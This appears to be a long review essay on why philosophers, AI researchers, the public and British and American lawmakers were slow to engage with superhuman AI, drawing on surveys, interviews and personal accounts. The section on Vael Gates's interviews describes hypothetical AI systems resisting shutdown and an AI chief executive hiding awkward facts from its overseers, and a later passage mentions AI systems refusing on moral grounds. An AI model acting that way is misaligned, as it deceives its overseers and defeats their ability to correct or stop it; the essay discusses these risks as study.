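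Forstmann and Burgmer, in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, found similarly mixed beliefs when they asked 1,074 people how far they agreed with eight theories of mind and matter. Two of the most popular theories were that a non-physical mind and a physical body act on each other, and that the mind depends entirely on physical processes but can't be fully explained by them. These two theories are, strictly, incompatible. Forstmann and Burgmer had earlier found that many people who accept dualist statements also accept physicalist ones. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), people generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

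Dualism is common enough that it could explain the slow engagement with superhuman AI, but many people seem to hold it loosely, more as part of their religion than as a view about what brains can do. They are therefore less likely to have drawn conclusions about machines from it.

Philosophers are a useful comparison because they have thought about the question and are less dualist than the American public. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, which covers 1,785 philosophers who answered in 2020, 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32% towards non-physicalism. On a question specifically about consciousness, 22% chose dualism. Yet Chalmers complained in 2010 that philosophers had shown little interest in superhuman AI. This suggests that dualism is not the main obstacle, since philosophers should otherwise have taken up the subject well before everyone else.

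### Whether dualists expect less of machines

The closest evidence on this comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The survey asked roughly half of each group whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do various tasks as well as a skilled human. Subjective experience here means perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view, which is what most people mean by consciousness.

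| Task | Public who said it needs subjective experience | AI researchers who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Work as a teacher | 38% | 23% |
| Run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Write a bestseller | 26% | 16% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

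Many people think that some work requires a mind that feels, which supports the explanation, but the answers depend heavily on the task. Most arguments that superhuman AI would be powerful or dangerous concern science, politics and money, and for each of these more than 60% of the public said that a machine wouldn't need to feel anything. On scientific theory, the public and AI researchers differed by only about six points, roughly the most that chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

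People who think that a task requires experience may still expect machines to do it, because they may expect machines to have experiences one day. The public's median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist was 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The average estimate of the chance that none ever will was 37%. Most of the 31% who thought that science requires experience would still have expected machines to become capable of science, unless they were unusually sure that machines can't have experiences.

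People also seem to be dualists about some mental activities and not others. In *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*, Cruz and Mata (2026) found that the more strongly people associate an activity with felt experience, the more they attribute it to the soul or spirit. For activities such as falling in love, people leaned towards the soul when they had to answer quickly and towards the brain when they had time to think. Time made no such difference for reading a map, which involves little feeling. If this is how most dualists see the mind, they have no reason to deny that a machine could be better than people at mathematics, engineering or planning a war, though they may doubt that it could love anyone.

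*Davinci the Dualist*, by contrast, reports that people consider thoughts less likely than other traits to show up in the brain. If people place thinking itself outside the brain, they are much closer to doubting that machines can think. The two findings may differ because one question concerned where an activity comes from and the other whether a trait would be visible in the brain. Neither study covered what machines will be able to do, so neither shows that people's beliefs about the brain lead them to doubt thinking machines.

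Some evidence suggests that people separate ability from consciousness. Participants in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a computer was ever to become conscious and how likely one was ever to surpass humans in moral intelligence. The averages were 2.28 for consciousness and 2.62 for moral intelligence. Both are low, but the difference is too large to be chance, so some participants must have thought a machine more likely to surpass us morally than to become conscious. Morality seems more closely tied to feeling than chemistry does, so if they can think this about morality, they can presumably think it about chemistry.

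Polls from different years give a rough check. At least half of the US adults in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey gave machines better than even odds of outdoing the typical person at almost all economically relevant work by 2028. If 83% of adults already believed in a soul or spirit then, at least

$$50 + 83 - 100 = 33\%$$

of them believed in a soul and also gave machines those odds. So for a third of the country, at a minimum, believing in a soul did not lead to low expectations of machines. The calculation says nothing about the rest, and belief in a soul is a broader thing than the belief that thought isn't mechanical.

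In a few small studies, religion has the opposite effect from the one the explanation predicts. In an experiment described in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, people who had written down reasons to believe in God attributed more mind to a robot than people who had written reasons against. The effect may come from arguing against a widely held idea rather than from religion. In a conference poster, *Perception of Souls in Technology*, Lugo and Rutchick (2018) report that believers in God saw machines as more lifelike than non-believers did. Both results are weak evidence, but there is no strong evidence in the other direction.

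Religious beliefs can also give people reasons to expect more of machines. In *Could Robots Become Religious?*, Dorobantu argues that theology is more open to genuinely religious robots than naturalistic accounts are, because those accounts trace religion to humans' particular bodies, needs and evolutionary history. Turing had already pointed out that an omnipotent God could give a machine a soul. A dualist who thinks souls join any body that can work with them might even expect a machine organised like a human brain to receive one.

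### Ability without consciousness

Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that many users attribute some degree of consciousness to chatbots, which suggests that these users don't firmly resist mechanism. The finding is compatible with the scepticism in other studies, because "some" can mean very little. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study in which people rated an AI's capacity to suffer before and after a game in which it claimed to be sentient. On a scale where 100 means a human capacity, the average rose only from 9.5 to 15.1. In an older study that the paper cites, people credited a social robot with about as much capacity for fear, pain and embarrassment as they did a dead person.

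In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public gave a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed. People seemed to doubt that present machines have experiences more than they rejected machine minds in principle. Even so, the public was more inclined than AI researchers to think that machines will never have experiences, with a median estimate of 25% among the public and 10% among researchers.

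A deeper problem with the explanation is that superhuman AI need not be conscious, so people can believe that machines could have consciousness, superhuman ability, both or neither.

| | Machines could outperform people in practically every field | Machines couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines could be conscious** | David Chalmers | No well-known holder |
| **Machines couldn't be conscious** | Christof Koch | Geoffrey Jefferson |

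Only Jefferson's position fits the explanation. He wanted a sonnet written from felt emotion and didn't believe a machine could feel any. Koch, a neuroscientist, argues that digital computers could become more intelligent than people and still feel nothing, because he thinks consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, not the program it runs. A religious person who believes only beings with souls are conscious could agree with Koch about what computers will do.

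The position in the empty cell is also coherent. Someone could think that a machine might feel pain and pleasure but never be very clever. People regard cats in roughly this way. In the PhilPeople survey, 89% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some cats are conscious.

Chalmers, a dualist himself, is the hardest case for the explanation. He is best known for arguing that conscious experience is something beyond the physical processes in the brain. But he thinks that those processes produce all our behaviour, and that a machine organised in the same way would be conscious too. He later wrote one of the most careful defences of the idea that machines will far exceed human intelligence. Dualism is a reason to doubt superhuman AI only if one also believes that the non-physical part of the mind does something no machine could do.

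Physicalists can also doubt that machines think. John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. In the philosophers' survey, 67% said that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Since 52% were physicalists, at least about a fifth of the philosophers appear to have been physicalists who deny that following a program is enough for understanding. This overlap is approximate because fewer philosophers answered the question about the room. These physicalists can still expect the room to give excellent answers, as Searle's thought experiment assumes it does.

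### Tasks that stop counting as intelligence

People tend to stop calling a task "intelligent" once a machine can do it, which is some evidence for resistance. Conitzer found AI researchers joking about this in 2016, and AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

The habit could make people slow to notice progress. Suppose that in 1990 a man lists ten tasks that need real intelligence, none of which machines can do, and over the next thirty years machines learn to do seven of them. If he crosses out each task as soon as a machine does it, reasoning that it can't have needed intelligence after all, he will always find that machines can do none of the tasks left on his list, even though they have progressed from none of the original ten to seven.

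A man who crosses chess off his list of ten tests of intelligence after a machine wins at it may be protecting a belief that humans are special. He may also have learned that chess was a poor test, as AI researchers did when the winning machine proved useless for anything else. Removing chess was a correction, but it should also have made him less confident in the other nine tests.

If belief in human uniqueness causes the habit, dualists should cross out more tasks than physicalists. Nobody seems to have tested this. However, AI researchers also have the habit, and most of them think machines can write books and judge cases without feeling anything, so the second interpretation is more likely in their case.

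The habit may soon affect tasks that the public regards as especially human. People already use chatbots as companions and therapists. If patients start to do as well with a machine as with a skilled human therapist, the 68% who thought therapy requires subjective experience will have to decide either that the machine feels something or that a therapist never needed to. Both groups will have accepted that the machine can do the job, but only the first will have changed their minds about machine consciousness.

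### Whether people who doubt machine minds worry less

The last part of the explanation, that belief in souls led people to ignore AI, has the least support. If it were true, religious people should be calmer about AI, but *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports the opposite from two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, those who were more religious saw AI as more of a threat. The second survey also included questions about whether God created humans in his image and whether people should avoid "playing God", because such beliefs might explain the link.

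If that is right, a belief in human uniqueness can make AI more alarming, because a machine that imitates a human being intrudes on something sacred. A person who feels this way is thinking about AI, but not necessarily about superhuman AI. She might object to a chatbot that hears confessions without ever having considered whether machines will take over scientific research. *It's not human*, an essay in the Christian magazine WORLD, mentions warnings that AI could cause human extinction, then suggests that the most pressing challenge may be to the uniqueness and dignity of humans as reasoning creatures. The writer's belief in human uniqueness affects how he ranks the dangers, but it doesn't lead him to ignore any of them.

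The autumn 2026 polls are also evidence against the idea that believers in souls ignore AI. Quinnipiac found that 73% of US adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If the share who believed in a soul or spirit was still 83%, as Pew had found, at least 56% of adults both held that belief and were concerned. Some of them, like other respondents, may have been thinking of people misusing AI.

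Doubt about machine consciousness could still keep people calm by making AI seem less dangerous. In the 2024 survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Many people may imagine that a machine must want things as we do before it will turn against us. If they are also certain that machines will never feel anything, they have a reason to relax, even if they expect machines to outperform people at every kind of work. The usual objection is that a machine can pursue a goal without feeling any desire for it, as a chess program pursues checkmate. Whether many people infer safety from a lack of feeling is unknown, but this seems a more promising way to connect dualism with calm than the claim that dualists expect machines to be stupid.

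A long chain also produces only weak effects unless every part of it is strong. Suppose that more dualist people expect less of machines, with a correlation of 0.3, and that people who expect less pay less attention to AI, again with a correlation of 0.3. If dualism affects attention only in this way, the correlation between dualism and inattention is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09.$$

Dualism would then account for less than 1% of the differences in attention between people. Correlations of 0.3 are respectable in research on attitudes, so the explanation could be true and still explain very little about who engaged.

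This argument could understate the importance of dualism. If nearly everyone in a country believes in souls, the belief can't explain why some people engage and others don't, but it might have slowed the whole country down. However, public attention to AI grew quickly after ChatGPT's release, while belief in souls showed no sign of falling. The American figures were 83% in 2023 and 88% in the more recent survey, although the questions weren't the same. Religious belief among scientists seems just as stable. Demertzi and colleagues cite surveys in which about 40% of scientists believed in a personal God in the early twentieth century and about the same share did eighty years later. Belief in souls could have made people harder to impress in 1970, but it can't have been a firm barrier, because people began to pay attention to AI without first giving it up.

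A better test would first ask a few thousand people what they think about the mind, what they expect of machines and where they rank superhuman AI among their concerns. A random half would then read the strongest case that thinking is a physical process, and the others would read something about the brain that has no bearing on dualism. If the explanation is right, the first half should come to expect more of machines and then rank superhuman AI higher. If they became physicalists but ranked superhuman AI no higher, that would be evidence against the explanation.

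### Objections that don't depend on a soul

Some people resist the idea of superhuman AI for reasons unrelated to dualism. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who works on the ethics of AI, objects mainly to the word "superhuman". She argues that a superhuman being would have the powers of a human and more, as Superman does when he loves, grieves and doubts as well as flies. In her view, flight alone would not make him superhuman, since we don't call a rocket superhuman for flying or a cheetah superhuman for running faster than we can.

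The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that today's AI systems have no feelings and no sense of their place in the world, so even a system that beats us at many tasks isn't "more than human". She thinks AI companies and researchers hide this by changing the definition. The field's old goal was a machine equal to a human mind. OpenAI instead defines artificial general intelligence by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans "on a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that these definitions leave out everything people do that isn't a task. A father playing with his daughter, for example, is behaving intelligently, but he isn't looking for the most efficient solution to a problem. She fears that if we accept the new definitions, we will come to see ourselves as slow and faulty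 machines, as employers have encouraged workers to do since the Industrial Revolution.

Vallor raised some of these points with Bengio at a conference in September 2023. He interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" and then asked why a silicon machine shouldn't be able to perform any computation that a brain can. This would be a good reply to a dualist, but Vallor's argument doesn't rely on dualism. She argues that human intelligence includes much more than today's AI can do, whatever the brain turns out to be. She considers computational theories of the mind mistaken or incomplete as accounts of how the physical brain works, but finds it conceivable that brains do some kind of biological computation. She reports that Bengio later returned to the question and seemed to look for common ground.

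A stronger reply is that the argument concerns what we should call these machines, not what they could do. A forklift can crush someone without being superhuman in Vallor's sense. A machine that could outdo every scientist, general and politician at their work would matter enormously, even if it had never loved anyone and we didn't call it superhuman. Vallor largely accepts this. She agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unreliable AI into infrastructure and weapons is dangerous, and that there is an urgent need to govern it. Her resistance to the idea of superhuman AI hasn't led her to ignore AI.

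Her argument does raise a real difficulty about measurement. Bostrom's definition covers wisdom and social skills as well as science, but benchmarks mostly test things with right answers, so a company could announce superhuman AI based on test scores when nobody had measured its wisdom. Superhuman performance may also be impossible in some activities, such as the father's play with his daughter, because a machine that plays better is no substitute if she wants to play with him.

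AI Myths sets out a different objection, from the AI researcher François Chollet, which doesn't depend on the existence of a soul. He argues that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, bodies and surroundings. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably do badly, though it has far more computing power than the octopus's own. So making an AI's "brain" bigger needn't make it more capable in the world. AI Myths supports the argument by pointing out that AI systems at the time could each do only one narrow task, such as playing Go or labelling images. That support has weakened, because a single language model can now write programs, translate and answer examination questions in dozens of subjects.

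Accepting that the mind is mechanical need not lead someone to engage with superhuman AI, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett is the clearest example. He argued throughout his career that the mind is a product of physical processes, and he accepted that a machine could in principle have one. Yet his *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* compares the idea of AI surpassing its creators and taking over to an urban legend, which spreads because it combines a little scientific plausibility with a thrilling ending.

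Dennett worried that people would hand control to machines that can't think, through steps that each make sense at the time. We let calculators do our arithmetic and satellite navigation find our way, and he expected doctors to defer to diagnostic programs once these were more reliable than any human. A doctor who overruled such a program could face a malpractice suit. He saw no area of human work that was clearly off limits to machines, and thought it irrelevant whether they were conscious. People might eventually lose the skills they need to manage without the machines, or trust the machines with decisions far beyond their competence.

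Dennett also thought that people credit machines with too much mind, whereas the usual explanation, resistance to mechanism, implies that they credit them with too little. He wrote that whenever a program does something impressive, people imagine an agent like themselves inside it, even though its power comes from leaving out everything that makes a human mind distractible and emotional. The studies of chatbots support him only in part, since people attribute very little feeling to chatbots. But someone can deny that a chatbot feels anything and still trust its medical advice far too much, which is the mistake Dennett feared most.

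Dennett believed that alarm about superintelligence distracts people from the more immediate danger of deferring too much to machines. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe didn't make readers less concerned about present harms, which counts against his claim as it applies to individuals. The two dangers also share a cause, because people will be tempted to give a machine more authority as it becomes more capable. Dennett's description of AI as "basically clueless in almost all regards" fit his example, IBM's Watson, much better than it fits the AI of 2026. If machines become competent in most fields, the habit of deferring to them would make it harder to take back control from one with bad goals.

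## Reports from scientists, universities and legislatures

Dennett thought hard about superhuman AI before he dismissed it. Most scientists, academics and politicians never gave it that much thought, and their views about the mind explain little of their inattention. The subject may have threatened their reputation, income or peace of mind, or they may have thought it was somebody else's job. People rarely give such reasons in surveys, so most of the evidence comes from long interviews and people's accounts of their own past.

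### What AI researchers told an interviewer

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 people about the future of AI. Almost all had submitted papers the year before to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. The interviews recorded their views before ChatGPT was released and the public became alarmed about AI.

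*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* covers 11 of the interviews, which were video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates cold-emailed the researchers and paid them for their time. Gates left AI safety out of the invitation, which should have reduced its appeal to people who already cared about the subject. But very few people replied, and Gates thought this biased the sample towards friendly people.

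Gates asked whether machines could ever replace people in all current jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. The interviewees then considered two arguments that such machines would be dangerous. One was that engineers can't translate everything people want into a mathematical goal, so a highly intelligent system would pursue something people hadn't quite intended. The other was that such a system would have a reason to stop people from turning it off. An AI chief executive that needs approval for its plans might, for example, leave awkward facts out of its memos. Many interviewees gave more than one answer as the conversation went on.

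| Claim | Researchers who answered | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such machines will exist one day | 96 | 73 | 30 | 9 |
| They will miss their designers' intentions, which is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 | At least 18 |
| They will resist being turned off, which is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 | At least 15 |

Nearly a fifth of the interviewees both accepted and rejected the same argument about designers' intentions within an hour, which suggests that many had no settled view. This is more consistent with neglect of the subject than with considered disagreement, although some interviewees may have been thinking aloud.

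Only about a third of those who expected such machines thought they would come within fifty years. Researchers who said in interviews that the machines would never come most often gave the weak-evidence explanation, that they couldn't see a route from current progress.

Those who rejected the arguments about danger commonly said that engineers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would design the system's goal so badly. Some pointed out that people don't reliably do what others intend either. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought humanity faced worse large-scale risks.

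Gates also asked 55 of them about working on the problem. Thirty said no at some point, 13 said they might be interested, and three already worked on it. Most of those who declined either felt that it wasn't their problem, because they had other skills, interests and positions, or wanted to see an example of the danger in a current system first. Nearly everyone who was interested needed to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Many interviewees assumed that companies, governments or society were taking care of it.

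This division of labour is sensible for each researcher, just as patients benefit when a heart surgeon leaves kidneys to a specialist. But hospitals employ kidney specialists, whereas almost no one had the job of thinking about superhuman AI, as Bostrom had complained in 1997. A researcher who had never looked into the matter could easily have believed that someone had that job.

Reputation and money aren't among the most common reasons, but they may still have mattered, since few people tell a stranger that they avoid a subject to protect their salary. If money had strongly influenced people's opinions, researchers in industry should have been much less willing than academics to accept the arguments. Among academics, 44% accepted both arguments. The share was slightly lower among researchers in industry, but only 21 interviewees worked solely in industry, so the difference could be due to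 chance. Researchers whose papers were cited more often were also more likely to accept the arguments. Fear for one's reputation could explain this, because an established scientist risks less by holding an unusual opinion, but so could greater experience.

There is a further reason to doubt that fear kept most of them silent. Thirty of the 55 who accepted the argument about designers' intentions had never heard of AI alignment, the field that studies it. They can hardly have been hiding their opinion of an argument they had just met (unless they knew the idea under another name, as some of Field's respondents seem to have done). About 57 of the 97 hadn't heard of alignment, and 39 or so had. The shares who accepted the argument were therefore roughly

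$$\frac{30}{57} \approx 53\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{25}{39} \approx 64\%.$$

The margin of error for the difference is about 20 points, so prior knowledge of the field may have had no effect. But about half of the newcomers accepted the argument as soon as somebody explained it, so their earlier inattention probably had more to do with nobody having raised the subject with them than with resistance.

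Gates wrote to most of the interviewees again that summer, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. A lasting effect didn't necessarily mean that Gates had persuaded them, since about 60% of those who hadn't accepted the argument about designers' intentions reported one, compared with 45% of those who had. Expressing interest didn't predict action either. None of the 11 people who had said they might work on the problem and who answered the later question had done anything new, while 7 of 28 who had said no reported that they had.

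These counts are rough because one person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody checked it thoroughly. To avoid annoying sceptics, Gates also tended not to ask them whether they would work on the problem, so the true share of interested researchers is probably below 13 in 55.

### Bengio's account of looking away

Yoshua Bengio, an eminent AI researcher, has described his own inattention to catastrophic risks from AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for him. He went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

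So he was calm between 2019 and 2022 even though he knew the arguments, and the reasons he gives are mostly about evidence. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. He also supposed that human-level AI would work quite differently from current systems, in which case nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and left it to them.

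When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, because it had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 then reasoned better, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. Bengio had spent over two years working on what he thought such systems lacked. He now estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, and after reading more about safety he concluded that nobody knew how to keep such a system under control.

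He says the emotional difficulty began there, because accepting the danger meant asking whether his life's work was good. He thinks people naturally prefer to brush that question aside or look for a comforting argument. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

This is good evidence that the subject was painful for him, but it is less clear that the pain caused the delay. His career and identity were built around AI as much in 2019 as in 2023, so they can't explain why he changed his mind when he did, whereas the new systems can. His attachment to his work may have made Russell's book less persuasive and led him to look for ChatGPT's mistakes. But someone with no career to protect who believed human-level AI was a century away might have put the book down just as calmly.

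His account also comes from someone who changed his mind and so had to explain why he used to think otherwise. In retrospect, an ordinary error can look like avoidance. Researchers who stayed calm don't write essays about looking away, because they don't think they did. Suppose 100 researchers put the danger out of their minds because it upset them, and another 100 because they judged it remote. If the same new AI system changes the minds of ten from each group, all twenty may later say they had been avoiding the subject. We couldn't work out the size of either group by counting their essays.

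A scientist who had gone from alarm to calm would probably attribute his old alarm to emotion in the same way. Bengio thinks that biases still affect his own reasoning, and he urges people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like someone to convince him that we need not worry. Because his present opinion runs against his wishes, it is a little more credible than an opinion that suits the person who holds it.

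Bengio also describes a professional habit that could keep scientists quiet even without fear or self-interest. In 1939 Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction. According to Szilard, Fermi thought the conservative response was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's rule suits a scientist deciding what to claim, but not anybody deciding whether to prepare. Conitzer found that AI researchers had learned Fermi's kind of caution especially well after their field failed to deliver on earlier promises.

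### Legg and the "lunatic fringe"

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, helped to popularise the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a machine able to do practically any intellectual task that people can. He told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up AGI in job interviews, including how soon it might arrive and how dangerous it could be, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how candidates reacted. He said that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had both thought him "pretty crazy" for giving human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028.

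Legg's forecast is on record in a 2011 interview. The account of his colleagues' reaction rests mainly on his memory, and now that his unpopular idea has become respectable, he may remember more scorn than there was. Bengio's essay supports the substance of Legg's account, because it confirms that until 2023 Bengio expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. People who thought AGI ridiculous were presumably less likely to apply to a company founded to build it, so if many applicants found the subject strange in job interviews, AI researchers elsewhere probably found it stranger.

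If raising the subject could make researchers look foolish, we would expect some who were privately worried to say nothing. Russell reported knowing such people. But Legg's story is also consistent with nobody hiding anything, since a colleague who thinks a forecast absurd has no reason to repeat it. To show that ridicule caused silence, we would need evidence that researchers believed the forecast but kept quiet about it, preferably from letters or diaries written at the time.

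Hinton's case better fits the idea that employers' interests keep experts quiet, because he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the risks. But TIME reports that he had changed his mind only that year about when superhuman AI might arrive. His job may have delayed his public warning by some weeks or months, but it doesn't explain his silence in the decades before he believed there was anything to warn about. Bengio had no such employer to leave, and he spoke out at about the same time.

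### Specialists who judge their own subjects

Shane Legg argues in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025) that many members of the public are ahead of the experts. People outside technology tell him that AI already seems intelligent, because it speaks more languages than they do and can explain their tax return. Specialists, he says, like to feel that their own subject is "very deep and special" and that AI won't really touch it.

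This is close to what Turing said about intellectuals, but Legg adds two explanations unrelated to pride. Specialists often judge AI by something they tried a year earlier, when the systems were much worse. They have also learned that most predictions of enormous change turn out to be wrong. Legg accepts that ignoring such predictions is usually a sound rule, but he objects that specialists apply it without looking at what is driving the change.

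He told the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, that AGI would arrive within ten years. He said every faculty, including law, medicine, education and economics, should work out what it means for its subject. He thinks nowhere near enough people are doing so.

The public may take AI more seriously than professors do, as Legg's comparison suggests, but partly because people overrate it. By Legg's definition, those who say that AI already has human intelligence are wrong. He thinks that even "minimal AGI", able to do what people can typically do, hasn't arrived, because present systems are poor at learning new skills over time and at reasoning about what they see. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he still gave it even odds of arriving by that year.

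Specialists can also see mistakes that other people miss. Suppose an AI system answers 100 legal questions and gets 20 wrong, but the wrong answers all sound plausible. A layperson who catches two of the mistakes will think the system is 98% reliable, while a lawyer who catches all 20 will put it at 80%. The lawyer will seem more sceptical, but her estimate of the current system is correct. She would be wrong only if she assumed that it would make just as many mistakes in five years.

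One could test Legg's claim by asking lawyers and doctors to forecast how well AI will do in both law and medicine, then comparing their forecasts with the results. If each group underestimates AI in its own field but not in the other, professional pride or something like it is affecting their judgment. If people's forecasts about their own field turn out to be more accurate, Legg is wrong. Without such a test, his claim rests on his memory of conversations, as recounted on a podcast made by a company that sells AI.

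Some critics think AI researchers have the opposite fault. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a keynote speech, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that researchers were concentrating on the wrong risks. The journalist Alex Reisner made a similar complaint about Bengio, who had spoken of AI systems deceiving their creators and of powerful people misusing them. Reisner objected that Bengio hadn't mentioned the fake videos already affecting public debate or the mental-health problems that chatbots were causing.

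The complaint about Bengio seems unfair as a judgement of his career. He worked on discrimination by AI systems and helped to produce a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, well before he worried about extinction. Tufekci's question is harder to answer, because an academic has limited time. If she is right about which harms matter most, a sociologist who ignored superhuman AI to study how social media affects elections made a good choice, and we don't need a theory about pride or fear to explain it.

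### What lawmakers had heard, and what held them back

Politicians decide which dangers a country prepares for, but few have time to study any one danger closely. Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez and her colleagues at ControlAI, a campaign group, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians about the risk of extinction from AI. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

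According to García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 80% to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. One told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones".

She thinks the main obstacle was a shortage of staff and time. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Staff often said they wanted to learn about AI but had no time. Lawmakers welcomed a chance to ask questions they feared were silly. Several, mainly from the House of Commons, said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits but they seldom heard about its risks.

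Other lawmakers doubted that anything needed doing, or that anything could be done. One was confident that a company's board would stop an AI system that posed unacceptable risks, since "that is what boards are for". Some asked how anyone could control superhuman AI when governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. This is much the same helplessness that Theusch, the truck driver, felt, though the lawmakers have far more power than he does. Some people she met also assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against anyone. That supports the suggestion that doubts about machine consciousness keep people calm by making AI seem less dangerous.

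García Martínez found that her listeners' reactions depended heavily on who else was worried. When she said that AI could cause extinction, they wanted her to prove it. When she showed them the 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, they read down the list of signatories, and some remarked on famous names such as Bill Gates. The arguments were the same in both cases. We would expect this if people had been waiting for others to react, though it is also sensible for a busy person to rely on experts.

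When ControlAI asked for public support, one in three of the lawmakers agreed to back a statement acknowledging the risk of extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. García Martínez treats this as better evidence than praise, because politicians are polite to visitors even when they think a meeting was a waste of time. At least two of the group's supporters in the House of Commons, John McDonnell and Desmond Swayne, later helped sponsor an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, which demands more than signing a statement.

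The group has an interest in this account. ControlAI campaigns for laws against developing superintelligence and says it has helped citizens to send more than 195,000 messages to politicians in support of such laws. Its work consists of supplying information, so it suits the group to find that lawmakers lacked information and changed their minds when they got it. It also met only people who agreed to a meeting. Just over a third of 70 is about 25 members of the House of Commons, or

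$$\frac{25}{650} \approx 4\%$$

of the total. Those who thought the subject absurd had an easy way to avoid García Martínez, which was to ignore her emails.

Still, parts of the account seem credible because a campaigner gains little from reporting that lawmakers felt helpless or thought company boards would deal with the problem. Anyone can also check the shortage of staff. And if a third of the lawmakers signed after a single briefing of about 45 minutes, a firm objection can't have been what held that third back before. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* puts the later total at more than 110 British supporters, so the early results weren't just luck.

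American lawmakers had also begun to talk about the subject, but often with other dangers in mind. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a discussion in Congress that turned to fears of destruction. The worries members raised included civil servants giving sensitive data to chatbots, pornography that uses real people's likenesses, and AI systems that refuse on moral grounds to let the armed forces kill. By September 2026, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

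### Money for silence and money for talk

Companies that expect to earn a great deal from AI have a reason to discourage politicians from restricting it. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that advanced AI frightened him and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House of Representatives' task force on AI, he said that being scared wasn't enough to legislate on and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. His Republican counterpart, Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, said that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous.

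The timing fits the view that lobbying slowed Congress down, but doesn't prove it. Lieu's question is reasonable for anyone drafting a law, and another year had passed without a catastrophe. Obernolte may have agreed with IBM before the conversations began, since lobbyists often meet politicians who are already sympathetic. A better test would compare lawmakers the companies visited with similar lawmakers they didn't, and check whether the two groups held the same views beforehand. It would also have to count visits from the campaigners, who lobby too.

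Some of the lawmakers García Martínez met suspected that technology executives talk about superhuman AI to attract investment, because a product that might one day threaten humanity must be very powerful. She calls this a fair concern, but answers that Bengio and Hinton give the same warnings without a company to promote, and that some employees of AI companies risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

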